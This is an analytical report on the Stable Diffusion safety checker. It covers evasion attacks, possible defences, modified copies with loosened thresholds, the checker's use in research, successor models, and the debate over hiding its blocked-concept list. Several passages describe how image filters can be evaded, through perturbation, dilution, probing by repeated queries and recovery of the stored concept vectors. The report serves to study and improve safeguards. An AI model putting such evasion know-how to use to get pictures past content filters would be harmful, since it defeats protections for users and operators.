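Another important limit of the test for Stable Diffusion is that Qu and colleagues changed the pixels of finished pictures. NIST lists this kind of control over the tested input as the capability that evasion attacks use, but a person who types a prompt into a website doesn't have it. The service checks the picture before the user can edit it, so the user can influence the pixels only indirectly, by changing the prompt.

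The robust accuracy of zero is therefore most relevant to a website that uses the checker to screen uploaded pictures, because the uploader controls every pixel. A service that edits uploaded pictures is an intermediate case, because the user supplies the original but the model redraws it before the checker runs.

Indirect control is still some control, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, report that evasion of post-generation filters is still possible.

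It is less clear how many people would try to evade the filter. Someone who wants explicit pictures from Stable Diffusion can run the model at home without one. Evading a filter makes more sense for people who lack a suitable computer, who want a better model that is only available through a hosted service, or who want to post pictures on a site that screens uploads.

Evidence from another field suggests that real evaders often choose simpler methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had used simple image edits rather than calculating gradients. If people who evade image filters behave the same way, ordinary weaknesses such as dilution probably matter more in practice than the alterations in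 UnsafeBench. But this is only one study, and it concerns a different activity.

### What each defence buys

The most obvious defence for a hosted service is to keep the filter's weights private, so that an attacker has to work from the service's responses. According to NIST, recent techniques can still succeed this way, typically in fewer than 1,000 attempts. But those attempts have to run on the service's own machines, where the operator can count them, charge for them and close an account that submits hundreds of nearly identical pictures.

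Keeping only the thresholds private would help much less. An outsider could still calculate every similarity and its gradient from the public encoder and vectors, and the existing thresholds would be a good guess at the new ones. A private classifier on top of public CLIP would be better, but it would share the encoder's weaknesses. NIST counts knowledge of how a system represents its inputs as a form of gray-box access.

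A service can also give less feedback. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) argues that an adversary can learn where the safety boundary lies from an obvious block. Its method suppresses the part of a generated picture that best matches an unsafe meaning, while trying to preserve the rest. This could make a private filter harder to probe, but it would not hide the Stable Diffusion checker's boundary, which anyone can read from the code and weights.

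**Adversarial training** makes the classifier itself harder to fool. Developers generate altered pictures during training and train the classifier on them with the correct labels. NIST lists this as one of three kinds of defence that have held up, but warns that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The safety checker's makers didn't train a filter, so to use this defence they would have to retrain CLIP's image encoder and then set the thresholds again.

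Randomised smoothing, another of the three, runs a classifier on many copies of a picture with random noise added and takes the most common answer. For some pictures, this mathematically guarantees that no alteration below a certain size can change the result. With 100 noisy copies, the checker would need 100 passes through its image encoder instead of one. Formal verification, the last of the three, proves mathematically how a network will behave, but NIST says that it scales poorly, so it would be difficult to apply to CLIP's 24-layer image encoder.

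None of these methods would help against dilution. They protect against small changes to a given picture, whereas dilution produces a different picture, such as a crowded street scene instead of a close-up.

Larger models may offer some protection even without training on deliberately altered pictures. After Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA further on their own labelled, unaltered pictures, its average robust accuracy rose to 0.952 on UnsafeBench pictures and 0.912 on a separate collection of AI-generated ones. Its lowest result on any method was 0.884. That is much better than the safety checker's zero, but it comes from a single test by the people who built the model. NIST notes that researchers have often broken defences that looked strong at first. In one case, Tramèr, a co-author of the study that recovered the checker's concepts, and his colleagues defeated 13 such defences with attacks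 designed for each one.

Using several different checks also makes evasion harder. According to Google's image generation documentation, the image model on its cloud platform can refuse a request, one filter can block the prompt, and another can block the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also describes safety classifiers that screen the training data. An alteration that fools an image classifier doesn't affect a prompt filter, and it can't put explicit pictures back into the training data.

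In *DiSCO*, Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026) propose an additional safeguard against harmful pictures that get past existing ones. Their method adds text to the prompt to steer the model toward safe pictures. It needs only 25 safe and 25 unsafe examples from the system and no access to the system's internals, so a service could add it without retraining anything.

Layers sometimes fail together. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says that combining safeguards strengthens protection overall, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given 10 attempts. That figure is for AI models in general, not image filters specifically.

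Each added filter also blocks some harmless pictures. At the rates Leu and colleagues found for Conceptual Captions (4.7% for the safety checker and 7.5% for LAION's detector), a service that blocked every picture flagged by either filter would block between 7.5% and 12.2% of harmless pictures, depending on how often both flagged the same one. The pair would also provide less security than two independent filters would, because both use embeddings from the same public version of CLIP.

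## Where else has the checker been used?

Developers have added the safety checker to other image programs, public demos and moderation services, and have ported it to other programming languages. Researchers have used it to label images and to compare with their own filters. The surrounding code sometimes changes, but the concept vectors and thresholds usually come directly from CompVis' weights file. Most later image models do not include the checker.

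### Other pipelines and other languages

In diffusers, a pipeline is a ready-made program that loads the parts of an image model and runs them in order. Hugging Face's *Text-to-image*, the documentation for the main Stable Diffusion pipeline, lists the checker as one of seven parts. Other pipelines built on the same model adopted it, including Imagic, which edits a photograph according to a written instruction. A copy of the Imagic pipeline on the code-hosting site GitVerse imports the checker directly from diffusers.

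Safe Stable Diffusion, the diffusers version of Schramowski's Safe Latent Diffusion, has its own variant of the checker. According to Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the pipeline returns flagged images in a separate field, so developers can inspect them. By default, the pipeline steers the model away from 20 topics, including violence, suicide and drug use. But if its checker keeps the usual 17 concepts, the checker can catch only the sexual images that the steering fails to prevent. Hugging Face has deprecated the pipeline and no longer tests it. MindSpore Lab has ported the pipeline, including the checker, to MindSpore, Huawei's framework for running AI models.

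Bumblebee, the Elixir library, runs Stable Diffusion without the checker unless the developer adds it, whereas the diffusers pipeline normally loads it unless the developer removes it. When the checker is added in Bumblebee, each picture gets a true-or-false safety label, and the program blacks out the unsafe ones. Without it, the pictures have no safety label. Bumblebee's version of the checker returns only the final decision, so a developer who wants the 17 margins has to change the code.

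In *Stable Diffusion with Core ML on Apple Silicon*, Orhon, Siracusa and Wadhwa announced that macOS 13.1 and iOS 16.2 would support the model through Core ML, Apple's system for running models on its devices. Apple's conversion instructions treat the checker as one of the four networks that make up Stable Diffusion, along with the text encoder, the U-Net and the decoder.

A converted checker on Hugging Face, made for a community model called AbsoluteReality, returns the filtered picture, a flag and all 17 concept scores. It also accepts the adjustment as an input, so an app can change it for each picture without editing the filter. The file's description calls this input a bias that trades precision for recall, and suggests using the scores to tune it.

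The converted file also stores most of its weights compressed to 6 bits each, so each of these weights takes one of at most 64 values from a shared table. This rounding could slightly change a picture's similarities, which matters because the filter's thresholds differ by hundredths. The file's description includes no measurements of the effect.

### Copies that changed the code

In April 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI put a demo of *EvoSDXL-JP* online. This image model for Japanese prompts builds on SDXL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion. The demo includes a copy of the checker's code, hosted on Hugging Face. The one important change is that the main function returns only the flags and does not alter the pictures, though it still computes every margin in the usual way.

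The checker flags the same pictures as the original, but the demo program now needs separate code to block them. In a duplicate of Sakana AI's program, that code displays a warning and a blank white image, though whoever made the duplicate turned the check off. A developer who copied the checker but forgot the blocking code would have a filter that detected explicit pictures and still showed them.

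A second demo contains an identical copy of the modified file, and a proposed change to another SDXL demo adds nearly the same loading code. The developers of a research demo did not alter the file and kept the blackout. They noted in the file's first lines that they had copied it from diffusers.

In a copy of the checker that the user kollof uploaded to Hugging Face, the adjustment starts at −0.008 instead of 0, so an ordinary picture needs a similarity about 0.008 higher before the checker blocks it. The table shows the result for a picture with a similarity of 0.195 to a blocked concept whose threshold is 0.19.

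| Version | Margin without a special-care match | Margin with a special-care match | Blocked picture becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original in diffusers | 0.005 (blocked) | 0.015 (blocked) | Black |
| Sakana AI's copy | 0.005 (flagged) | 0.015 (flagged) | Whatever the calling program shows |
| kollof's main function | −0.003 (passes) | 0.015 (blocked) | Black |
| kollof's ONNX function | 0.005 (blocked) | 0.015 (blocked) | Black |

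A special-care match removes the looser setting by changing the adjustment to 0.01. In kollof's main function, a match therefore makes the filter stricter by 0.018 instead of 0.01. But a match is also less likely, because the −0.008 adjustment applies to the first special-care test too.

The ONNX function in the same file has a worse problem. kollof set its adjustment to −0.01, presumably to reduce false positives, but that value is added only to the special-care scores. A picture with a similarity of 0.204 to a special-care concept whose threshold is 0.20 would have matched in the original, but now it scores −0.006 and doesn't. The change therefore relaxes the filter only for some pictures that resemble children, which the makers wanted to filter more strictly.

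kollof also added a line that records how many blocked concepts each picture matched. That is still less than the full list of scores, but more than the original tells its users.

### Moderation services

People can use Replicate to run the checker on any picture, AI-generated or not. One version, published by the user zsxkib, had been run 576 times by 1 July 2026. Each run typically finishes within 107 seconds and costs about $0.024, although the filter itself is free to download. If each run checks one picture, 1,000 pictures cost about $24, slightly more than Qu and colleagues paid for GPT-4V.

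The service's page reproduces CompVis' model card, which is a poor guide for anyone buying moderation. The card lists the filter's direct use as identifying "NSFW" images but doesn't list the concepts it checks for. The sections on training data, metrics and results contain only the words "More information needed". The card also includes a warning to use the model with diffusers and not with transformers, another Hugging Face library, but its sample code imports the checker from transformers.

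littletry, in *nsfw-filter-custom*, offers a version with an adjustable threshold, which had about 1,300 runs by 8 August 2026. At an offset of 0 it uses the original thresholds, and higher values make it less strict. The direction is the opposite of the adjustment in the original code, where a higher value makes the filter stricter, so a developer moving between the two could easily loosen the filter by mistake.

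littletry adds that the offset does not relax special-care detection. This could mean that pictures matching a special-care concept keep the original thresholds for all 17 blocked concepts. It could also mean only that the three special-care tests stay the same. In the second case, an offset above 0.01 would more than cancel the special-care adjustment, and pictures of children would face a looser test than in the original filter.

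These run counts are small, but they cover only two pages on one website and don't include runs of the checker on people's own machines.

A service that has a "safety checker" may not be using this filter. Replicate describes the safety checker on its SDXL and Flux models as a guard against nudity, violence and other unsafe content. The Stable Diffusion checker has no concept for violence, so Replicate either uses something else, perhaps alongside it, or overstates what the filter detects.

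### The same filter on different pictures

Someone who adds the checker to a new image model normally gets the thresholds its makers chose by hand in August 2022. In a forum thread about Stable Diffusion 2.1, a user asked whether the checker would differ between model versions. radames, who had been answering questions there, didn't believe that anyone had trained it on a specific version. That is right, since nobody trained the filter as such, but the thresholds may still suit some models better than others.

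SDXL's pictures measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, twice the width and height of the first Stable Diffusion's, but the checker still shrinks them to the same size as before. This makes no difference to a portrait that is merely larger, but it matters when SDXL uses the extra pixels for small details. A figure 64 pixels wide now shrinks to the width of one CLIP patch instead of two.

A picture's shape also matters, because the standard preparation step keeps only the central square. Stable Diffusion's square output loses nothing, but a 4:3 photograph loses a quarter of its area and a 16:9 one loses about 44%. A service that screens uploaded photographs this way leaves part of most of them unchecked. It could check several overlapping squares instead, but that would take more computing and probably produce more false positives.

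Many of the copies load their image preparation settings from ViT-B/32, a smaller version of CLIP than the one in the checker. The mismatch is harmless because both versions use the same picture size and colour scaling. Loading the smaller version's encoder would be an error, since its vectors have a different length and meaning.

The UnsafeBench scores of Qu and colleagues showed that the filter isn't necessarily less accurate on photographs than on generated pictures. Its accuracy is more doubtful in the use its makers intended, checking the output of image generators, as newer models' pictures look less and less like those of 2022.

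### The checker as a research instrument

Researchers sometimes use the checker to label thousands of pictures quickly, because it is free and easy to run. *From Seed to Harvest*, by Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, used it this way. Other researchers use it as a baseline, an existing method that a new one should beat.

*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, includes the safety checker as a baseline called "CLIP-Distance". The researchers ran the code that Rando and colleagues published with their study. They describe the checker as a comparison with 17 fixed phrases and don't mention the special-care concepts.

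Their mixed test collection penalises the checker for missing violence and firearms, but it also favours the checker by leaving out harmless pictures of people, which are the safe pictures a nudity filter is most likely to get wrong. All 237 of its safe pictures come from PASS, the collection without people.

A different problem arises when researchers use the checker to judge a method that is supposed to make an image model safer. They generate pictures with and without the method, run the checker on both sets, and compare the shares that it flags. Let p be the true share of unsafe pictures, r the checker's recall and f the share of safe pictures that it wrongly flags. The share it flags in total is

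m = r × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that r is 0.6 and f is 0.04, and that the method cuts the unsafe share from 40% to 10%. The checker flags 26.4% of the pictures before and 9.6% after. The apparent reduction is 64%, while the true one is 75%. This error is easy to correct if the researchers know r and f, because the formula gives

p = (m − f) / (r − f).

The correction works only if r and f stay the same, and a safety method may well change them. For example, a method might remove no explicit content but make the pictures more like paintings, which could lower the checker's recall from 0.6 to 0.3. The flagged share would then fall from 26.4% to 14.4%. The method would appear to have removed almost half of the explicit content, although 40% of the pictures would still be explicit. Even the corrected formula, with the old value of r, would put the unsafe share at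 19%.

The checker may be useless for measuring harms outside the list. If it flags violent pictures just as often as harmless ones, r equals f, and m stays at f whatever the true share is. A method that removed all violence would then get the same score as one that removed none. Piao (2026) similarly reports that older detectors work well on fixed categories such as sexual imagery but can't generalise to unseen harmful concepts.

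If developers tune a safety method until the checker stops flagging its pictures, the method may also share the checker's mistakes. The model may learn to avoid whatever the checker flags, including some harmless foods, and still produce explicit pictures that the checker misses.

Schramowski avoided part of this problem by measuring Safe Latent Diffusion with Q16 and NudeNet instead, and counted a picture as inappropriate if either flagged it. *DiffGuard* (2024) starts from the limitations of existing filters and proposes one that works on text rather than pictures.

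The most direct safeguard is to have people label a sample from both sets of pictures. About 100 unsafe pictures from each set are enough to estimate a recall of 0.6 to within roughly 10 percentage points. If the two estimates differ by much more than that, the method has probably changed how well the checker detects unsafe pictures, and comparing flagging rates is unreliable.

### What later image models use instead

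For Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, Stability AI used LAION's NSFW detector to remove explicit pictures from the training data and dropped the checker from the model's configuration. In the forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, samulik asked how to get the checker back, and radames replied with code that attaches it by hand.

Attaching the checker didn't always work. Another user in the thread got "None" instead of a list of labels, even for very explicit pictures, because their version of diffusers was outdated. Upgrading fixed it. "None" means no check took place, so a program that treated it as "nothing found" would let every picture through.

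Filtering the training data also produces false positives, which are harder to notice than a black square. For Stable Diffusion 2, Stability AI discarded any picture that LAION's detector scored 0.1 or higher. Leu and colleagues used a much more lenient cut-off of 0.7, and the detector still flagged many harmless pictures of women, so a cut-off of 0.1 must remove even more. Stability AI acknowledged that the filter had been too conservative and had reduced the number of people in the training data. It relaxed the filter for version 2.1 a few weeks later.

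SDXL followed in 2023. Its diffusers pipeline doesn't include the checker, according to a reply in *SDXL Safety Checker*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum. The reply includes code for adding it. By default, this code returns the original pictures along with their flags, so it doesn't block anything. But if the developer requests the pictures as arrays of numbers, the flagged ones come back black, because the checker overwrites the arrays it receives. Apple's conversion command for SDXL also leaves out the checker.

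| Model | Year | Includes the 2022 checker in diffusers? | Other safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 2022 | No | Filtered training data |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2023 | No, has its own classifier | Same classifier also blocks watermarked pictures |
| SDXL | 2023 | No | No image filter in the pipeline |
| FLUX.1 | 2024 | No | Separate classifier in the developers' own code |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | No | Filtered training data |

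The filter in DeepFloyd IF, from a research group at Stability AI, is the closest to the original design. It keeps the CLIP encoder but replaces the 17 phrases with two small trained classifiers, one for explicit content and one for watermarks. If a picture fails either test, the filter returns a black image.

Rombach and Esser, who helped create the first Stable Diffusion, are among the founders of Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models. The company did not use the checker for these models. Its own program for FLUX.1 used a small image classifier from Falconsai, while the diffusers pipeline had no filter. For some later open models, including FLUX.2, the company reported filtering the training data, and its licence required users to apply a content filter or review the images by hand. Users can choose a better filter than the 2022 checker.

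The old checker has nevertheless remained in diffusers. Hugging Face's 2026 documentation for version 0.38.0 still lists it as part of the main Stable Diffusion pipeline. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) covers versions 0.41.0 to 0.42.1, all released in October. In those versions, Hugging Face deprecated ONNX support and removed some old names for another model's pipeline, but the notes include no plan to remove the checker. Someone who loads Stable Diffusion 1.5 through diffusers in late 2026 therefore very likely still gets the August 2022 filter, with the same 17 concepts.

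## Should the list of blocked concepts have been kept secret?

The makers had a fair reason to hide the explicit words, but no good reason to hide what kinds of picture the filter blocks. They could have stated in one sentence of the documentation that the filter checks only for nudity and sexual content, which would have told developers most of what they needed without printing any explicit terms.

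### Why the makers hid the words

The makers explained the secrecy differently to the public and to researchers. In the model's documentation, natolambert wrote that hiding the concepts would make reverse-engineering less likely. When Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and the people who had built the model into diffusers, the team said it wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. It also acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect.

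These aims justify different amounts of secrecy. The makers had to conceal the subject as well as the words to hinder reverse-engineering, because anyone who knows the subject can guess the words more easily. But they could have spared users explicit language by putting the list in a separate file behind a warning, as Rando and colleagues did with the disturbing pictures they generated. Much of the list is mild anyway ("sexual", "nude", "18+", "explicit content"). Rando and colleagues considered sparing users a valid concern but thought the drawbacks of secrecy outweighed it.

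### What users asked for and what they got

In the discussion under natolambert's text, one reader asked for less than the full list, requesting "at least broad hints" about what the filter detected besides nudity. The reader explained that some people want to be sure that certain things don't get generated, and others want to know whether the filter hides too much. In a follow-up, someone asked two colleagues whether they could add more information, but the thread contains no answer.

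The reader assumed that the filter detected something besides nudity, but the only other thing it detected was sexual acts. So even someone who had read the documentation closely enough to question it misunderstood what the filter covered. Another user asked on GitHub for the original concepts, and the developers didn't point to LAION's list.

The filter's model card appeared in November 2022, more than six weeks after Rando and colleagues had published the words they had recovered. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists CLIP as the parent model and ViT-L/14 as the encoder. It contains a warning against using the filter to create hostile environments for people, and several paragraphs on bias, mostly from OpenAI's model card for CLIP. It doesn't include the concepts, the thresholds, the special-care rule or any mention of the study.

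Some of the card's many blanks are harmless, such as those about training data, since nobody trained the filter on labelled pictures. The blanks under evaluation matter more, because a developer could not learn how often the filter made mistakes. The "Developed by" and contact fields also contain only "More information needed".

The card includes OpenAI's warning that CLIP's performance and biases can depend heavily on which categories a developer includes, but it doesn't list the categories the filter's makers chose. It gives the encoder's name, which is useful for recovering the blocked concepts, but leaves out their subject, which is useful for building a safe product. The card was added in the last of the three commits to CompVis' repository.

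### Does security depend on the secret?

Rando and colleagues draw their first argument for disclosure from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key has to remain secret. An army can easily replace a key that the enemy has learned, but if security depends on a secret design, one leak exposes everyone who uses it.

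Every copy of the filter contains the same 17 hidden concepts, and the makers can't change them on computers that already have the file, so keeping them secret isn't like keeping a key secret.

Kerckhoffs, however, was writing about ciphers, which can be strong even when the enemy knows the method. Image filters have not reached that standard. Every classifier in UnsafeBench made mistakes, and anyone who knows a filter's mistakes can exploit them, so a little secrecy might be better than none. A post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argues that obscurity does provide some security because it increases the work an attacker has to do, even though the post's author had helped to popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity".

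Recovering the safety checker's blocked words took about a minute of computing and some educated guesses. Someone trying to evade the checker could skip this step, because evasion requires the stored vectors, not the words.

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives a more general way to decide when secrecy is worthwhile. Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the US government, imagines a path with a pit hidden under leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but not a second who has heard about it. Secrecy therefore works badly when attackers can try many times and share what they learn. Swire's later paper, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, includes mass-market software among the cases where attacks are easy to repeat.

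By this test the checker was very poorly suited to secrecy, since anyone can probe it on their own computer and whatever they learn applies to every other copy. Rando and colleagues also published an online notebook that shows which concepts any picture matches, so even people who couldn't program could see why the filter had blocked an image.

Swire also describes how a defender can restore surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones between attacks. A hosted service can do this by replacing its filter every few weeks. It can also make testing expensive, which strengthens the case for secrecy, according to CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a Princeton blog post about Swire's argument. Once people had downloaded the safety checker, its makers could do neither.

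### Secret words, secret thresholds and secret weights

A developer can keep different parts of a filter secret, with very different results.

| Hidden part | What an outsider can still do | What a developer using the filter loses |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Calculate every score exactly | Knowledge of the scope and the reason for each block |
| Thresholds | Calculate every similarity and estimate the cut-offs from test pictures | Exact knowledge of how close a decision was |
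| Weights | Submit pictures and see the answers | The ability to run or inspect the filter independently |

The makers of the checker hid only the words for the blocked concepts. This was the least secure of the three options, and it withheld the information a developer would most need to understand the filter.

A hosted service can publish its rules in full while keeping its weights private. OpenAI did part of this with DALL·E by running the filter on its own servers and publishing a content policy, but Rando and colleagues criticise OpenAI for not disclosing exactly which concepts the filter blocked.

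### Would a published list have helped evaders?

Whether the list should have been kept secret depends partly on whether the filter checks the prompt or the picture. A user who has a text filter's list of banned words knows exactly what to avoid typing. The safety checker checks the finished picture, so leaving "nude" out of a prompt doesn't help if the picture still shows a nude person.

A published list shows prompt writers what the filter doesn't check for, such as gore. But any honest description of the filter's scope would show the same thing, even the broad hints that users had asked for, so this is an argument against documenting the filter at all, not just against publishing the list.

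The argument for keeping the filter's scope secret is weak, because secrecy hides more from developers than from people trying to evade the filter. People who want gore are the least likely to need the documentation, since they learn from their first prompt that the filter allows it. A developer adding the model to a drawing app for schools may never type such a prompt, and so may not discover the gap until a pupil does.

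Secrecy may still have discouraged some casual users, such as people on a hosted site who would have adjusted their prompts if they had known which concepts the filter blocked. The number of such users is unknown, and the effect could not have lasted long because the concepts were public within two months.

### What developers need to know

Rando and colleagues' second argument is that developers can't add protections if they don't know what is missing. A description of the categories covered would have been enough to show that violence, hate symbols and other content were missing. A developer who reads that a filter covers only sexual content knows to look for another filter for the rest, and doesn't need to know whether the list contains "areola".

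Knowing the exact terms also helps developers adjust the filter. If a museum wants an app that can produce classical nudes, its developers can raise the thresholds for "nude" and "naked" and leave the one for "naked child" alone. Without the terms, they would have 17 unlabelled thresholds and could only loosen the whole filter or experiment. The terms also help users investigate mistakes, such as why the filter flagged sausages and donuts in Leu and colleagues' audit, or Boykis' dolphins.

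The model card could have listed the categories and linked to a file containing the exact terms. That would also have met the team's wish to avoid showing users explicit words.

### Could a hidden list conceal censorship?

A third argument from Rando and colleagues is that someone could repurpose a hidden list for censorship. A company that redistributed the model would only need to replace one of the 17 vectors with the embedding of a politician's name or a banned slogan. The code and file size would stay the same, and users would see the usual warning about NSFW content.

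GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, shows that a hidden list can extend beyond its apparent purpose. It came with 1,170 blocked words stored as hashes. According to NYU's *Banned*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at the university, found that they included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" as well as offensive terms. He thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users. This falls short of political censorship, but users could hardly have judged that while the list was unreadable.

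The safety checker's list has no political entries, but while it was hidden, users had to trust the makers on that, and the filter sometimes behaved as if there were some. A user who saw it block swimming-pool pictures of Donald Trump in September 2022 could reasonably have suspected that his name was on the list. Once the words were recovered, Rando and colleagues could show that it wasn't. The blocked pictures they published had all matched "nsfw", and some had also come close to "uncensored" and "18+".

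Users could have checked a published list by encoding each phrase and comparing it with the stored vectors. A vector that matched nothing on the list would have shown that the list was wrong or incomplete. Outsiders can't check a hosted service's policy in this way, which makes hidden censorship a greater risk there. Rando and colleagues apply the same criticism to closed systems and note that DALL·E's secrecy had already raised this concern, citing a tweet by Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI.

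### What Rando and colleagues recommended

Besides open documentation, Rando and colleagues recommended a public, regularly updated record of each filter's known failures, modelled on CVE, the catalogue that security researchers use for software vulnerabilities. Whether to publish this record is harder to decide than whether to publish the word list. Software companies usually get time to fix a flaw before the details appear, but some weaknesses of an image filter, such as its trouble with small explicit figures in busy scenes, have no quick fix. A public entry would help evaders for as long as people used the filter, but developers would need the same entry to decide whether the filter was good enough for their product. Describing each type of failure without giving working examples could reduce the risk.

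"Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter" calls for a formal security policy and a dedicated contact. This recommendation is easy to follow and hard to argue against, because someone who finds a serious flaw needs to know whom to tell before making it public.

They also favoured staged releases, in which a small group tests a model before the public gets it, although they admitted that users dislike waiting. Stability AI did release Stable Diffusion in stages, but it added the safety checker so late that early testers had little chance to examine it. Hugging Face's *Ethical guidelines for developing the Diffusers library* (2023) later listed staged release as a safety mechanism for particularly sensitive cases. The list, which Hugging Face says is incomplete, includes Safe Stable Diffusion but not the safety checker.

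Their last recommendation was to remove sensitive pictures from the training data. Stability AI says in *Stable Safety* that it does this for the versions of Stable Diffusion it develops alone. Filtering the data doesn't remove the need for openness, because a company can also publish or hide the rules of that filter. For example, outsiders could see how strict the filter for Stable Diffusion 2 was because Stability AI disclosed its cut-off.

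### What newer safety models disclose

Large companies now publish a good deal about the image-safety models they give away. Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, for example, includes the full text of ShieldGemma 2's three policies, which cover sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content. The sexual policy prohibits "explicit or graphic sexual acts" and gives erotic nudity as an example. Developers can tell from this that a plain medical or artistic nude might pass, whereas the 2022 checker has concepts for nudity of any kind.

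Google also reports results for each policy, from a test with about 500 pictures per policy. For sexual content, precision was 87.6% and recall was 89.7%. For violence, precision was 80.3% and recall was 90.4%. Google warns that the model is very sensitive to how a policy is worded. The technical report, *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), includes an email address for correspondence.

Meta's Llama Guard 4 checks both text and pictures. Its card, available in project-free-llama's copy, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, defines 14 categories of hazard, one of them for text only. It also includes test results that are unflattering but that developers need. When a conversation included a single picture, the model caught 41% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 9% of safe ones.

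NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) also discloses a weak result, an accuracy of only 55% on one outside test. NVIDIA estimated false positive rates of 0.1% to 6% by running the model on three collections that the company assumed were entirely safe.

| Filter | Scope given on its card | Test results | Where to report problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checker (2022) | "NSFW" | None | "More information needed" |
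| ShieldGemma 2 (2025) | Three policies in full | Precision, recall and F1 for each policy | Email address in the technical report |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 14 defined categories | Recall and false-positive rates | Invitation to report vulnerabilities |
| Nemotron 3.5 (2026) | Categories from a named public dataset, or the user's own policy | Accuracy, F1 and false-positive rates | Link for reporting vulnerabilities |

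The comparison is a little unfair to the 2022 team, which was working quickly in a new field and had far less to build on. Published results also have limits, since companies choose their own tests. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the model card for a competitor to ShieldGemma 2, reports an F1 score of only 54.9% for ShieldGemma 2 on UnsafeBench, well below the 85.0% to 93.7% in Google's own test. The gap is probably due in part to UnsafeBench covering 11 categories while ShieldGemma 2 has policies for three, which readers can work out only because Google published those policies.

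Shieldstral, released in August 2026, has no fixed list to hide. The operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture contains sexually explicit material, and the model returns a score between 0 and 1. Mistral argues in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) that no single set of categories is right for every product. The operator therefore decides whether to keep the policy secret, and can show users the exact rule that a blocked picture broke, which the safety checker's warning never did.
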